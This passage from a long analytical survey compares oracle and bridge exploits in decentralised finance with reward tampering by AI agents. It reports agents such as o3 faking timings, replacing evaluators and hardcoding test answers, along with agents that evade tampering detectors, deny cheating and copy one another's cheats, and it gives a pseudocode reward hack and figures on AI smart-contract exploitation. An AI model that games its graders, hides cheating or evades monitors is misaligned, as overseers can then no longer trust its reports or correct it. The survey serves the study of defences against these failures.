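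The approval scores came from a network that the researchers had trained using secure access to the true rewards. A real supervisor would have to judge the long-term value of actions without that access. The experiment therefore shows that decoupling protects good feedback, but it doesn't show how to get that feedback in the first place.

The detector missed none of the tampered episodes when the researchers tried it on an ordinary agent that it had not seen before. They then trained a new agent with a penalty whenever the detector reported tampering, and ended the episode if the detector was more than 50 per cent confident. This agent learned to turn back and forth between the blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered without ending the episode in 46 per cent of cases. Harvest's attacker had stayed below the 3 per cent check in much the same way. A detector that works on existing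 agents may fail once training rewards agents for getting past it.

### Detecting tampering when all measurements agree

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) tests detectors on a harder case, in which several measurements all wrongly indicate success. It introduces four datasets of text or code, each with a trusted part, where the measurements are always right, and an untrusted part, where they are sometimes wrong. A detector can learn from the measurements in both parts but never receives the true answers for the untrusted part.

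In one dataset, a short program puts a diamond in a vault, and code for a "robber" and a "protector" then makes changes. Three measurements check the shine of the vault's contents, their hardness, and whether the printed list includes a diamond. In one example, the diamond is gone but all three measurements indicate success, because a rock that is just as hard remains and the code that checks the shine and the list has been replaced.

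The researchers trained language models to predict the measurements, then looked for signs of tampering in the models' internal data. One of their methods trains a classifier to recognise cases where the measurements disagree, since these probably include failed attempts at tampering. It then looks for the same signs in cases where all the measurements are positive. This can work only if successful tampering resembles failed tampering.

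Each method's score was how often it ranked a real success above a fake one. On the diamond dataset, four methods beat the simple baselines. According to the paper's text, none of the four came close to a classifier trained on the true answers, but according to a summary table, all four did. On a dataset of stories about an AI with a profit target, the method based on disagreements did best but was still far from perfect. On a dataset of computer functions with test cases, the simple baselines did better than the new methods.

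The researchers created the fake successes themselves instead of training a system to tamper. They acknowledge that the diamond dataset, where the methods did well, is the least realistic. A real system might leave strong traces of failed tampering, but two of the other datasets contain none.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments have trained agents that could tamper and measured whether they did. Their results can't be compared directly with scores for detecting prepared examples, but they show that ordinary training still leads to tampering when tampering is easy. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), part of the agents' reward was a signal of their own satisfaction, which they could alter. They tampered with it in all 80 training runs, across four settings. In one setting, only 1 of 20 runs solved the task, compared with all 20 when tampering was impossible.

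Those agents did worse at the task than the best plan for their reward would have. In cases where the researchers calculated that plan exactly, it involved tampering once or twice and still reaching the goal within 13 steps, much like the robot that covers one sensor and then cleans. Perhaps the easy reward kept the trained agents from learning the task. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) reports a similar failure. Among agents given an extra reward to help them learn, adding a free reset action cut the number of runs that solved the task from 20 out of 20 to 4. These agents learned less than agents trained without the extra reward, although the two groups used different random seeds.

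An agent can also gain reward from a faulty sensor without tampering with it. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) simulates a legged robot whose motion sensor fails when the robot moves fast and hits the ground hard. The failure adds ten times the contact force to the reward. A standard learning program trained with this fault did worse on the intended task than one trained without it.

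The same paper includes a robotic arm that gets a false bonus for staying in one small region for 15 steps. Random movements almost never trigger the bonus, and agents typically found it only when their assigned target lay inside the region. Testing a sensor with random actions could therefore miss a fault that an agent finds while doing its task. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that the damage can also persist in agents that rewrite the code around them, since later versions inherit the changes.

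Work on remedies still relies on approval. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent to maximise only its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing the action's outcome, because otherwise a false result could earn approval. In the paper's experiments, tampering could return when the overseer saw outcomes first.

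One test of the training method MONA takes place on a small grid watched by a camera. The agent should score once with a box, but it can use another box to block the camera and then score twice. An agent trained in the ordinary way learns to block the camera because doing so earns extra points later. Under MONA, later points don't affect the training of the earlier action, so the agent has no reason to block the camera unless the overseer approves. In the published data, ordinary training led to cheating 91.5 per cent of the time and MONA never did.

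MONA doesn't prevent tampering that raises the reward in a single step. If covering a sensor had that effect, the agent would still learn to do it unless the overseer's disapproval outweighed the gain. MONA can also keep an agent from discovering good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose failures could do only limited harm.

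The overseer in the camera test had perfect knowledge of the task. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced it with classifiers trained on examples to predict whether an action would lead to intended behaviour or cheating. In the best run, the agent did not cheat, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent under the perfect overseer. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, whereas the original experiment used about a million. An agent that has barely learned the task may not have had time to learn to cheat, so longer training could improve its work or bring the cheating back.

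## Rewards read from simulator state and test programs

An agent can earn reward from a simulator or test program without doing the task, even though there is no camera to fool. This is possible if the simulator miscalculates what happens, or if the agent can change a number that the reward function reads. Collections of AI failures often group these two problems together, but they need different repairs. Better physics corrects a miscalculation but doesn't stop an agent from changing the numbers that determine its reward.

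### Errors in a simulator's physics

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers who breed programs by digital evolution. A computer copies a program many times with small random changes, scores each copy with a fitness function, and breeds from the best. The fitness function plays the same role as a reward function.

In the 1990s, Karl Sims bred simulated creatures made of connected blocks. When he selected them for swimming, some sped through the water by rapidly twitching small body parts. They were gaining energy from errors in the simulator, which used the Euler method. This method advances time in short steps and treats forces and speeds as constant within each step, and the resulting error grows steeply with the speed of the motion. For a weight bouncing on a spring, each step multiplies the energy by 1 + (ωh)²,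 where h is the step length and ω measures how fast the weight bounces. If ωh is 0.01, a hundred steps add 1 per cent to the energy, but if the weight bounces ten times as fast, they add 170 per cent.

In 1997, Robert Feldt used simulated evolution to produce control software for a system that stops aircraft as they land on a carrier. The software set the pressure on two drums attached to a cable, and gentle braking scored well because large forces strain the aircraft and the pilot. Programs with nearly perfect scores evolved almost immediately. They were creating a force too large for the computer to store, so the stored number sometimes rolled over to zero, which counted as gentle braking.

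Of these two, only the aircraft case counts as reward-input tampering. Sims' simulated world was wrong, but his creatures really did move fast in its water, and the fitness function read their speed correctly. Feldt's programs made the measurement false, so that it showed no force when the force was enormous. They did this by setting the pressure on the drums, which they were supposed to control, so restricting their access would not have helped, and Feldt instead needed a calculation that could handle large numbers.

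### A reward that the agent can write

The collection also includes an experiment with GenProg, an algorithm that repairs faulty software by evolution. The fitness function compared each candidate program's output with the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. One candidate deleted those files when it ran. With no correct output to compare against, the fitness function gave perfect scores to that candidate and all the others, so a missing value counted as success, as it did at Nomad.

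A few lines of pseudocode show the same weakness. Suppose a simulated robot should pack 20 boxes:

```
task_done = false
boxes = 0

pack_box():
    boxes = boxes + 1
    if boxes == 20: task_done = true

reward():
    if task_done: return 1
    else: return 0
```

The reward is correct as long as only `pack_box` changes `task_done`. If the agent can run commands in the same program, it can also get the reward with one line:

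```
task_done = true
```

An agent in training would probably find this line before the intended solution. Suppose an untrained agent acts at random for 100 steps, packing a box on 10 per cent of them and writing the value on 1 per cent. It has about a 0.2 per cent chance of packing 20 boxes and a 63 per cent chance of writing the value at least once. Nearly all the early rewards therefore come from writing the value, and training makes the agent do it more often.

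### Keeping the grader out of reach

The remedy is to give the agent and the grader separate permissions. The agent may change the warehouse, but not the grader's program or data. When the agent has finished, the grader takes its own copy of the warehouse and counts the boxes:

```
reward():        # runs where the agent cannot write
    if count_boxes(copy_of_warehouse) == 20: return 1
    else: return 0
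```

The agent can still set `task_done` to true, but this no longer earns a reward. However, the untrained agent now gets a reward in only 0.2 per cent of its attempts, so training starts slowly. Separation also doesn't improve the check. If `count_boxes` doesn't check the boxes' contents, the agent can pack 20 empty ones and still get the reward.

*OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long software engineering tasks, found that agents tried to exploit the grading in 38 of 2,912 trials (1.3 per cent) across fourteen models. One model, Inkling, edited the program that collected its changes, in order to hide changes outside the permitted files. Tampering with the grader never raised a score, because the grader used its own clean copy of the source code and the checks. Of all the attempts, eight earned some reward, which the researchers set to zero. The model with the highest rate of attempts, Argon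 (5.3 per cent), wrote shortcuts for the functions it could see, but they failed the hidden checks.

Coding tests make it harder to separate the agent from the grader because the grader has to run the agent's code. If that code runs inside the grading program, it could alter the grading even if the agent can't edit the grader's files. A safer grader runs the submission separately and accepts only its output.

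### What o3 did to its graders

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, describes agents that altered the grading in this way. Most of its examples come from OpenAI's o3. When asked to write a fast program for a graphics chip, o3 submitted one that found and returned the correct answer the grader had already calculated, and interfered with the timing so that the work seemed to take almost no time. In another run, o3 made the grader's comparison treat any answer as equal to the correct one. On a set of programming contest problems, it replaced the evaluator with one that always reported success.

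The false timing is clearly reward-input tampering. Copying the stored answer isn't, because the grader correctly measures the answer even though o3 didn't work it out. Replacing the evaluator comes close to changing the reward rule itself, which Everitt and colleagues classify separately. But the final score still depended on the evaluator's reports, so the replacement also fits the description of a false input.

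METR found cheating in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of at least 30 per cent. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench partly because it could see the whole scoring function. But the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and o3 used different supporting software, so the comparison doesn't show how much seeing the scoring function mattered.

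These rates are probably too low. For an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, METR compared two ways of finding cheats on RE-Bench: examining unusually high scores and having another AI model read the transcripts. Two cases were found by both methods, two more only by the AI reader, and one more only by examining high scores, for a total of five. If the methods missed cases independently, the estimated total would be 4 × 3/2 = 6, so one case escaped both. If cheats that are hard to spot one way are also hard to spot the other way, more than one escaped.

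METR points out that o3 received no reward for its scores in these tests. It infers that o3 had learned to cheat during training, in environments that resembled the tests.

### Wider misbehaviour after training

A model that learns to cheat on tests may also behave worse elsewhere. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this using reinforcement learning in production coding environments. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that learning to cheat there drastically increased deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the misbehaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

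*Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a later study of the same problem, gives an example of such cheating in which the submitted program ends before the tests have checked anything and returns the exit code for success. The grader treats this code as a pass, so the program has falsified the grader's input.

MacDiarmid and colleagues had more success with inoculation prompting, telling the model during training that cheating is allowed. One version in *Shallow Beliefs* asks the model to cheat whenever it can, because this helps researchers find weak environments. A model that cheats is then following its instructions, so training doesn't reward it for disobeying them. According to Rogero, nobody understands well why this works, and later research has found gaps. *Shallow Beliefs* also found that fine-tuning a model on synthetic documents did not prevent the wider misbehaviour. Inoculation doesn't repair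 the grader, so a model that keeps earning its reward by cheating may never learn the task.

### Rates in 2026

Cheating rates reported in 2026 range from below 1 per cent to above 60, partly because researchers count different things as cheating. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates of 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A newer Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, scored 8.0 per cent. Gray Swan also counts behaviours other than tampering with the scorer. In one example, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using, which harmed that team but did not falsify any measurement.

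Other high rates come mainly from agents that looked for the answer. Rogero cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of attempts on an early version of MirrorCode, a set of coding tasks, often by trying to obtain the grading rubric. The coding company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max, and the auditor judged that the model had retrieved a known solution in 63 per cent of the successful runs. The grader's input is still accurate when an agent submits a correct answer it has found this way.

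The UK's AI Security Institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. The share of runs in which a model tried to cheat ranged from 7.8 to 14.1 per cent, according to 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*. The models commonly searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the task, and probed the test software for leaked answers. That same month, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and several other victims during an evaluation, apparently to cheat on it.

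*Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 models on tasks that offered several shortcuts, including tampering with functions used in the evaluation. Cheating rates ranged from zero to 13.9 per cent. These rates also count agents that skipped checks or guessed answers from related data.

In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) tested Claude models on problems from ImpossibleBench, where the visible tests contain an error or a contradiction. No correct program can pass them all, so a model can pass only by cheating. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7 per cent), Opus 5.5 passed 2.8 per cent and Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7 per cent.

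The agents could edit the test file, but none of the 55 cheats that Ghosh examined left an edited test. Every one was a special case, which is code written to return the answer that the faulty test expected. For example, if a test wrongly expects 7 for one input, the program checks for that input and returns 7. The test is unchanged and its result is accurate, but the program doesn't solve the problem.

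Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, built a benchmark that allows both kinds of cheating. They looked for cheating with hidden tests, an AI judge and a direct check for edited test files. The judge worked very well in clear cases, and the hidden tests added little.

### How cheating spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examines what happens when agents can see one another's cheats. The study included 17 experiments and 20,111 agents across six commercial models, and most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. The agents worked on ImpossibleBench problems with one faulty test. They were instructed not to change or bypass tests or write special cases. If they couldn't complete a task, they could write ABORT and explain why.

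Seven per cent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read a record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, marked as accepted or rejected. When the record showed a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent when it contained only honest work. A single accepted cheat raised the rate from 9 to 86 per cent for gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

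That result doesn't show that Claude models resist bad examples in general. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues also found that cheating passes between agents, even from small models to stronger ones (*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, 2026). Vaid notes that in their experiments Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

Rejecting a cheat only partly protected against further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked better if it came before the cheat was marked as accepted in the record, when 20 per cent of warned agents cheated, compared with 82 per cent afterwards.

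Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each saw the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On one problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. Warnings from honest agents kept the share at 12 per cent. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

Probably very little of this cheating altered the grader's inputs. Vaid counted special cases, values adjusted against the rules to satisfy a test, and edited test files as cheating, but gives no separate figures. Only an edited test file would alter the grader's input, and Vaid's worked example is a special case. Ghosh found no edited tests among 55 cheats on problems from the same collection, though with different models. Vaid's setup also favoured special cases, because agents shared their code but each had a private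 copy of the tests, so an agent that edited its tests would not have changed anyone else's.

### Were the instructions unclear?

One reply to these findings is that the agent did what it was told and the instructions were at fault. This is plainly true of digital evolution, where a program cannot read instructions and is selected by a fitness function that its designers got wrong. Language models can read a rule, so researchers can test whether stating it changes the model's behavior.

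METR tested different prompts on the RE-Bench task on which o3 cheated most readily. As *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* explains, the model must speed up a training script without changing the resulting model, and the obvious cheat is to copy the finished model and skip the training. METR ran each version of the prompt 20 times and counted how often o3's first response contained a plan to cheat. Adding "Please do not cheat" had no effect. When METR asked for methods that the task's designer had probably intended, o3 planned to cheat in 95 per cent of runs, compared with 80 per cent for the original prompt, a difference of only three runs.

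The table compares this result with similar experiments from 2026. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) measured how often agents read the tests or a hidden solution under increasingly strong instructions.

| Experiment | Model | Original or weakest instruction | Explicit ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | o3 | 80% | 80% |
| Ghosh | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 37% | 2% |
| *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* | GPT-5.6 Sol | 16% | 0% |
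| *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* | GLM-5.2 | 25% | 5% |

The newer models responded much more strongly, but the wording may also explain part of the difference. METR's request was general, while Ghosh's extra sentence specifically mentioned special-casing tests. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* also found that o3 often cheated when told not to and that models were sensitive to prompt wording.

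A precise ban can also leave a loophole. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, GLM-5.2 had instructions not to read the contents of a folder, but it reasoned that running the files might still be allowed.

Unclear instructions don't explain most of the cheating, even where adding a sentence to the prompt reduced it. Ghosh tried three other sentences, none of which defined what was permitted, on the same 60 tasks. Sonnet cheated on 22 tasks with no extra sentence, 8 when told that an AI reviewer would check for cheating, 6 when told that there would be a human reviewer, and 6 when told only that the session was recorded. If Sonnet had misunderstood the task, a notice about recording should not have made much difference. Similarly, METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time.

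The reply is stronger against part of Vaid's result. The instructions to teams banned cheating but also included a sentence saying that code that passed the visible tests would be marked as accepted. An agent could take this to mean that passing mattered more than the ban. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when their instructions included that sentence, while 4 of 68 team agents cheated when Vaid left it out and the record was empty. But the ban was explicit, and the agents who copied rejected cheats could see that those cheats had failed.

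### Were the tests badly built?

A test is faulty if it rejects correct work or if an agent can pass it without doing the work. Tests that reject correct work are common. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports that OpenAI stopped using the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified partly because many of its tasks might reject a correct solution. An agent given such a task can pass only by cheating or by guessing what the faulty test accepts.

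ImpossibleBench sets impossible tests on purpose, so its rates don't apply to ordinary work. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) selected tasks hard enough to trigger reward hacking, so its rates need the same caution. *OWE-Bench* did not set impossible tests, and only 1.3 per cent of its trials contained an attempt at reward hacking. Vaid also found that a note that the test was faulty reduced copying from 86 to 44 per cent for gpt-4.1, but only from 95 to 81 per cent for gpt-5.6-luna.

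A faulty test makes cheating more tempting, but an agent can still report the fault, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in every one of Vaid's cases with an accepted cheat. Nor does cheating require a faulty test. METR had tried its tasks on people before giving them to o3. The people earned money for high scores, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in the way the models did. (People had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few did.)

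The complaint about insecure tests is better founded. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) identify eight flaws that recur in tests of AI agents and argue that designers should make such tests secure from the start. An agent can still try to cheat a secure grader, but the attempt earns no reward, so training has no successful cheating to reinforce.

METR likewise suggests that developers who catch a cheat during training should fix the scoring function instead of penalizing the model. A penalty may only teach the model to evade the monitor, as the agent in REALab learned to evade its tampering detector.

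## What the contract and reward cases share and where they differ

The table compares the main cases. In a "moved value" case, the input is true, but someone has changed the thing it describes. In a "forged report" case, a report passes a check although the event it describes did not happen. In a "deceived reporter" case, the reporter honestly passes on a false conclusion.

| Case | Input read | Who could change it | Cost of the change | How long it had to last | Kind of fault | Check that would have stopped it |
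|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest Finance | Current prices in a Curve pool | Anyone with enough money | Trading and loan fees | Part of one transaction | Moved value | A one-block delay between deposit and withdrawal |
| Inverse Finance | Very short average of INV's price | Anyone with enough money | About $1 million | To the end of a block | Moved value | A working 30-minute average |
| Mango Markets | MNGO's price on several exchanges | Anyone with enough money | Overpayment for MNGO, total unknown | Minutes | Moved value | A loan limit based on market depth |
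| Wormhole | Record of a signature check | Anyone | Transaction fees | Until the program read it | Forged report | Confirming the record's address |
| Nomad | Stored result of a message's proof | Anyone, by sending an unproven message | Transaction fees | One transaction | Forged report (missing value accepted) | Refusing zero as a root |
| Ronin | Five of nine signatures | Whoever got into Sky Mavis's systems | A break-in | Two transactions | Forged report with genuine signatures | Signers in unconnected organisations |
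| KelpDAO | One attester's signature | Whoever got into LayerZero Labs' nodes | A break-in and a flood of traffic | About an hour | Deceived reporter | Agreement with an outside data source |
| Robot hand | Evaluators' choices between clips | The agent | None | One clip | Deceived reporter | Depth cues in the picture |
| REALab | Distance between two blocks | The agent | A few steps | One reading or more | Forged report | Feedback stored out of reach |
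| GenProg | Files of correct output | Any candidate program | None | Until the comparison | Forged report (missing value accepted) | Treating a missing file as a failure |
| o3's evaluator | Evaluator's result | The agent | A few lines of code | Until scoring ended | Forged report | An evaluator the agent can't edit |

People wrote about these cases because the tampering worked, so the table can't show how often such attempts fail. It does show a difference in access. Anyone can trade in a public pool, so a lender that reads the pool's price can't stop attackers from trading there. In most of the reward cases, the agent could change the input only because the designers had left it within reach when they could have moved it. The robot hand is an exception, because the camera had to view the area where the hand worked.

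### When tampering pays

Tampering pays when

G > C + pL,

where G is the gain it releases, C is the cost of changing the input, p is the chance of getting caught and L is the resulting loss. G counts only what tampering adds to the honest alternative. A thief's honest alternative is usually worth nothing. An agent could have earned reward by doing its task, so an agent that is good at the task has less to gain.

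The attacker at Inverse Finance spent nearly $1.7 million on INV and got $14.5 million for the borrowed tokens. Even if the attacker lost all the INV, the attack was profitable unless the expected penalty exceeded $12.8 million. If the only penalty was having to return the $14.5 million, the chance of that had to be above 88 per cent for the attack to lose money on average. A pool roughly fifteen times as deep would have raised the cost of the attack, C, to about $14.5 million. A working 30-minute average price would instead have reduced the gain, G, to less than the attacker spent. An attacker could still have aimed for the full $14.5 million, but only by paying for a much larger price distortion, so a longer average can also count as raising C.

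At KelpDAO, G was the $193 million that the attackers borrowed against the released tokens. Outsiders don't know C, the cost of getting into LayerZero Labs' nodes and flooding the other data providers. Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) names two defences. Requiring several independent attesters raises C. A circuit breaker, which automatically limits the bridge or the amount of rsETH that lenders accept, reduces G. Runtime Verification sells formal modelling, which means listing every party a system trusts and working out what happens if each one fails. Formal modelling would have exposed the single attester, and so would reading the bridge's settings.

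The rate limit that Ahmadvand and colleagues modelled works the same way. Whether it would deter an attacker depends on C, but it protects depositors either way.

For the reward case, researchers tried different defences in REALab, the simulated world that stores feedback as the distance between two blocks. G is the extra feedback from moving a block, and C is whatever the agent gives up to reach it. Secure storage raises C above what the agent can give up. Decoupled approval leaves the blocks within reach but removes the gain, because the false feedback no longer favours the action that caused it. The penalty for detected tampering failed because the agent learned to evade the detector, which lowered p.

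| Effect of the defence | Inverse Finance | KelpDAO | REALab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower gain | Loan cap, longer average | Rate limit, cap on rsETH as collateral | Decoupled approval |
| Higher cost | Deeper pool | Independent attesters and data sources | Feedback stored out of reach |
| Higher expected penalty | Prosecution | Freezing the stolen money | Penalty for detected tampering |

Penalties have been the least reliable of these defences. Tornado Cash hid the source of the Inverse attacker's money, and a judge acquitted Avraham Eisenberg of wire fraud over the Mango trades. The freeze after the KelpDAO theft worked better, catching more than a third of what the attackers had borrowed, but it required somebody to find the money in time and have the power to freeze it, while a loan cap works even if nobody notices the attack.

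The condition determines which behaviour earns more. A thief estimates its terms beforehand and may get them wrong, but an agent in training needn't estimate anything, because the training procedure compares the rewards.

### Three pairs of similar cases

The KelpDAO exploit resembles the case of a robot whose reward comes from a separate camera. The robot can cover that camera and still see what it is doing. The KelpDAO attackers had a similar advantage because the altered nodes sent false data to the attester but correct data to the company's monitoring tools. An independent source of data, such as an outside provider or a second camera on another wall, helps in both cases.

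The two cases differ in who sees the false data. A picture taped over a camera lens looks the same to the reward function and to an engineer who checks the feed, whereas LayerZero Labs' monitoring would not have shown its staff the forgery. The truth about the KelpDAO transfer was still available on a public blockchain, where the counter showed that nobody had sent the message, but there is no such record of whether a floor is clean.

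The Nomad exploit resembles a GenProg case in which a candidate program deleted the files containing the correct output and the fitness function gave it a perfect score. Both systems treated a missing value as success and can be fixed the same way. The bridge should have rejected any message without a stored proof, and the fitness function should have given no score when the files were missing.

Unlike the GenProg candidate that deleted files, the thieves at Nomad didn't have to remove anything. Nomad already treated zero as valid, so they only had to send a message that had no entry in the contract's records. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, that is closer to gaming an existing error than to tampering. Each person who copied the Nomad theft also left less for the next, whereas the deletion in GenProg gave every other candidate a perfect score too. The score no longer distinguished good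 programs from bad ones, so the candidate that deleted the files gained no advantage.

Mango's oracle accurately reported a price that Eisenberg had moved. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether AI agents can find, exploit and repair faults in smart contracts, describes a reward with a similar weakness. An early version of its scoring gave an agent 0.3 points if its attack program compiled, meaning that it could be translated into runnable code. Agents collected the points by submitting empty programs. Both measurements were accurate, since the empty programs did compile and people did pay the inflated price for MNGO.

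The solution in both cases was to change the reward attached to the measurement; a more accurate measurement would not have helped. Huang and colleagues removed the bonus and now reward only profit. They made a similar change to the repair task after agents submitted patches that blocked the attack by rejecting every transaction. A patch now earns a point only if honest transactions still work. Under this rule, Gemini 3.1 Pro's patches blocked 98.9 per cent of the attacks, but only 1.1 per cent of its patches also passed the honest-transaction test.

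The two cases differ in what it takes to change the input and how long the change lasts. Eisenberg had to keep buying to push the price higher, and other holders could sell to him at the inflated price. An agent can write an empty program without spending anything, and nobody profits by counteracting it. MNGO's price later fell, leaving Mango with bad debt, while a program that compiles today will still compile tomorrow. Eisenberg also distorted the price, whereas the compile check accurately measured an early step towards the goal, which the designers rewarded separately.

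### Differences in the input

A token's price is unusual among these inputs because an attacker moves it by trading in a market, and anyone can calculate the attacker's loss from the pool's reserves. A lender can set its loan cap accordingly. Müller and colleagues measure that loss just after the attacker moves the price, before arbitrageurs respond. They also sketch a version in which the price has to stay distorted for a given time. That version would suit Inverse and Mango better than Harvest, where the distortion lasted only part of a transaction.

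Moving a market price away from its true value costs an attacker money because arbitrageurs trade against the change, but no arbitrageur corrects a variable in a simulator. An agent with permission to write `task_done = true` can simply do so, and making the true value larger or more complicated doesn't make this harder. Designers can slow the agent down by putting a sensor where it takes a long time to reach, but they have to work out the delay for each agent, and a more capable agent may find a quicker way. Most of the bridges resemble the simulator more than the market. For example, forging a message at Wormhole cost only fees, however much ETH the bridge held.

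A theft also ends when the money runs out. Once thieves had emptied Nomad's bridge, its flaw was worth almost nothing. Reward is a number, so it doesn't run out, and training makes a rewarded trick more common. In a simplified model, each round of training multiplies a behaviour's share of attempts in proportion to its reward. If an agent starts by using a trick in 1 per cent of its attempts, and the trick gets twice the reward of doing the task as intended, it would make up 56 per cent of attempts after seven rounds and 91 per cent after ten.

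A rate limit therefore has no close counterpart in training. On a bridge, it can hold the loss to, say, $1 million until someone stops the attack. A designer can cap the reward for each attempt, but if a trick earns the maximum, the agent will still learn to use it every time. The closest equivalent to an emergency stop is to halt training and return to a copy of the agent saved before it learned the trick, which requires knowing when that happened.

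Training automatically carries a trick from one attempt to the next. Methods of theft also spread, and Makina lost money in 2026 to much the same flaw as Harvest in 2020. But each new attacker had to learn the method and find a contract that still had the flaw and held enough money.

Finally, a blockchain keeps a public record of what attackers did on it. Researchers used such records to reconstruct the bZx attacks step by step and to check millions of bridge transfers. The public collection DeFiHackLabs contains 690 past attacks that anyone can rerun. The record doesn't cover events off the chain, though, so the public knows how attackers altered LayerZero Labs' nodes only because the company reported it.

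Researchers can add up the losses from contract attacks across a whole industry, but most rates of reward tampering come from their own experiments, often with tasks chosen to provoke it. This is because companies seldom publish the logs of training runs. METR, for example, could measure how often o3 cheated in METR's own tests, but it had to infer that o3 had learned to cheat in training.

### AI agents that look for exploitable contracts

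Because a blockchain's record is public, researchers can copy it as it stood just before an attack and have an AI agent attack the vulnerable contract on the copy, so no real money moves. Xiao, Killian and colleagues used this method for SCONE-bench, which they built in a project with Anthropic. It contains 405 contracts that people exploited between 2020 and 2025. The agent has an hour to find a flaw and write a program that leaves it with more of the blockchain's currency than it started with.

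Ten models, with eight tries each, together exploited 207 of the contracts (51 per cent), for $550 million in simulated money. Because some of the models may have read about these attacks in training, Xiao and colleagues separately examined the contracts that were attacked after the models' training data ended. The models exploited 55.8 per cent of these, worth up to $4.6 million, though two contracts accounted for 92 per cent of the value.

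SCONE-bench leaves out attacks that relied on stolen keys or on deceiving people, so it has no equivalent of the Ronin theft. It also starts each agent with a million units of the blockchain's currency, which on Ethereum would be worth billions of dollars, so the agents never have to find capital for an attack, whereas the Inverse attacker did.

EVMbench, from OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm, uses 117 flaws that auditors found in 40 reviews of contract code. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes separate tests of how well AI agents find, repair and exploit these flaws. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0 per cent on exploits, compared with 33.3 per cent for GPT-5, released about six months earlier. The agents attack a fresh local blockchain rather than a copy of a real one. EVMbench covers only one chain at a time and excludes attacks that depend on exact timing, so it can't test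 bridges and is a poor test of attacks on averaged prices. OpenZeppelin (2026), which sells audits, reviewed the dataset and found that at least four flaws labelled high severity were not exploitable in practice.

Two later tests on new attacks gave opposite results. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) collected 22 attacks that took place after mid-February 2026. The best agent identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases that could be graded. Five agents also each tried to exploit all 22, with six hours per attempt, but none of the 110 attempts made a profit. In May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) ran an updated SCONE-bench with 12 attacks reported after 1 January 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12, taking $35 million in simulated money.

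Mythos Preview was stronger than any model Peng and colleagues tested, but that explains only part of the gap. Claude Opus 4.5 exploited 13 of 20 fresh cases on SCONE-bench, while the newer Opus 4.6 exploited none of the 22 in the other test. SCONE-bench allowed eight tries and supplied the starting money. In the other test, agents had to obtain the tokens for the attack themselves, and many gave up after several failed transactions. A success rate from one of these tests is weak evidence of how agents would do on another test with different rules.

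#### Attacks that involve prices

Most of these tests don't report separate results for price manipulation. In *CyberChainBench*, 23 per cent of the 541 past attacks used price manipulation, and 32 per cent exploited errors in a contract's own accounting. Huang and colleagues count a case as price manipulation if the contract relied on a spot price that an attacker could distort within one transaction. That definition fits Harvest but not Mango.

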